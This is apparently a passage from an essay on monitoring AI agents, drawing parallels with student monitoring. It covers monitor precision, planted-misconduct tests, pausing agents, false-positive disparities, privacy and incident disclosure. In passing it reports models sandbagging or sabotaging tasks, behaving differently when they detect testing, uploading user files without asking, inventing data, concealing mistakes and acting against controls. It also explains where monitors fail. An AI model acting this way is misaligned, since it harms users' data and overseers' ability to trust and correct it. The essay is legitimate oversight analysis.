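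A less reliable monitor can still be valuable if it makes different mistakes. A probe that caught only 80% of the nine real cases flagged by the first monitor, but repeated only 5% of its false alarms, would leave 7.2 real alerts and 50 false ones, a precision of about 13%. The more sensitive second monitor, which repeated 30% of the false alarms, had a precision of only 3%. However, the probe would dismiss more than one additional harmful session each day. Until probes improve, a company could use them to decide which alerts people read first, but not to close any.

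### Finding what the monitor missed

Looking for missed cases by reading at random is as impractical for an AI company as it is for a school. In a month, the first monitor in the example would miss about 30 harmful sessions out of 30 million. Reviewers would have to read nearly 3 million randomly chosen sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

The company can instead instruct a model to misbehave in 1,000 test sessions, remove the instructions from the record and count how many sessions the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 900, its sensitivity to that kind of misconduct is between about 88% and 92%. This test doesn't require waiting for a real incident, and it puts no child in danger.

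A company can also test new safeguards by recreating past incidents. Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The model did not necessarily repeat the same behavior each time, because its output varies and the copies of the original situations were imperfect. A developer can account for the variation in output by running each situation many times, which a school cannot do with a student. If a model cheats in three of 100 runs, its true rate of cheating in that situation is probably between about 1% and 9%.

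Planted and repeated cases only test for misconduct somebody has already thought of. Most of METR's sandbagging records came from models instructed to sabotage the task, and a model that did so without instructions might leave different traces. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this awareness in relation to its fixed tests, and combines those tests with monitoring of real use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. The measured sensitivity is best read as an upper estimate for new kinds of misconduct, though it is still much better evidence than schools have.

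### Pausing an agent

Mild responses need less certainty, and pausing an agent is especially mild because a user can restart it in seconds. The break-even formula in the section on thresholds justifies an automatic pause even when only 0.9% of alerts are correct, if a harmful session is at least 111 times as bad as a needless interruption. Deleting the agent's work or closing the user's account would need much stronger evidence.

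A pause leaves the decision to a user who wants the job finished, so it can fail through alarm fatigue. Someone who has approved 20 harmless sessions in a row may approve the next one without reading it. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt people less. It should use the planted cases to check that this tuning removes only false alarms.

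Monitoring can also interrupt some agent users more often than others, just as student monitoring can flag some groups disproportionately. Suppose 1% of the million sessions involve computer security, and half of the first monitor's 1,000 false alarms come from those sessions. The false positive rate would be 5% for security work and 0.05% for everything else, even though the average is 0.1%. Users doing security work would lose more time, and some might switch to a tool with no monitor. A company should publish false positive rates by type of work and by language, which it can measure without recording anything sensitive about its users.

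### Users' data in agents' records

An AI agent has no parents or classmates who might learn its secrets, so the privacy and dignity objections that weigh heavily in schools don't apply to it in the same way. They still apply to the people in its records. An agent that answers a user's email sees the user's medical appointments and the names of other people who never consented, and an employer's agent may handle customer files.

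Some AI monitoring also studies the user. OpenAI has described a method that looks for a model's faults in real conversations by analyzing how people react to it. OpenAI's reasoning models look for subtle signs that something went wrong, including some the users hadn't noticed. This can reveal problems that no planned test would find, but it also means that software is drawing conclusions about people's reactions to evaluate the model.

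Shared errors between monitors make the privacy problem worse. In the example with a million sessions, people would read about 20 harmless sessions a day, or 7,300 a year, if the two monitors' mistakes were independent. With the 30% repeat rate, they would read 300 a day, or about 110,000 a year. A company, like a school, can reduce the exposure by hiding names and account numbers before a person reads an alert, and by deleting the text of dismissed alerts after a fixed time.

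Leaving agents unmonitored would carry privacy risks too. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI's models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user. A monitor that stopped such an upload would protect the user's data, even though it had to read that data first.

### Who hears about misconduct

An AI company that catches its own agent misbehaving has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company, and disclosure may embarrass the company. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected incident for its safety teams to review. The company aims to disclose incidents within six business days if they need no further investigation, and within 12 if they need a minor one. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details.

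Employees who think OpenAI is wrong to keep an incident quiet can formally raise it with senior leadership, but in the Tumbler Ridge case the company's leaders decided against telling the police. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards, so the company's promise is voluntary.

monika_j and Hobbhahn propose letting independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of its agents and would detect serious misconduct. METR's three weeks at OpenAI show that such access can produce a number the public would otherwise lack. An outside evaluator of AI monitors should publish coverage, sensitivity on planted cases, the false positive rate and the repeat rate between monitors, since a reader needs all four to work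 out how many harmful sessions reach a person.

### When reviewers can't judge the work

Reviewers can question an agent much as a counselor questions a student, but they are then relying on answers from the system they suspect, and some of OpenAI's models have invented data or concealed mistakes. An AI system may also act against the controls meant to catch it, which students can seldom do.

Reviewers may not understand the work they are reviewing. METR's investigators were experts with unusual access, and they still had to delegate much of their reading to AI. They warned that the AI may have made errors they hadn't caught, and that its biases had probably influenced their own impressions. More reviewers would have helped with the volume, but they would still have faced transcripts too long to read in full.

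Checking a few sessions very thoroughly could limit the problem. Experts could spend a day on each of 100 of the monitor's verdicts, half of them dismissals, and reach their own view before seeing the monitor's explanation. If they disagreed with 10, the monitor's error rate on that mix of cases would probably be between 5% and 18%. This would take 100 working days, which is feasible for a large AI company, but it would measure only the errors that an expert can recognize in a day.
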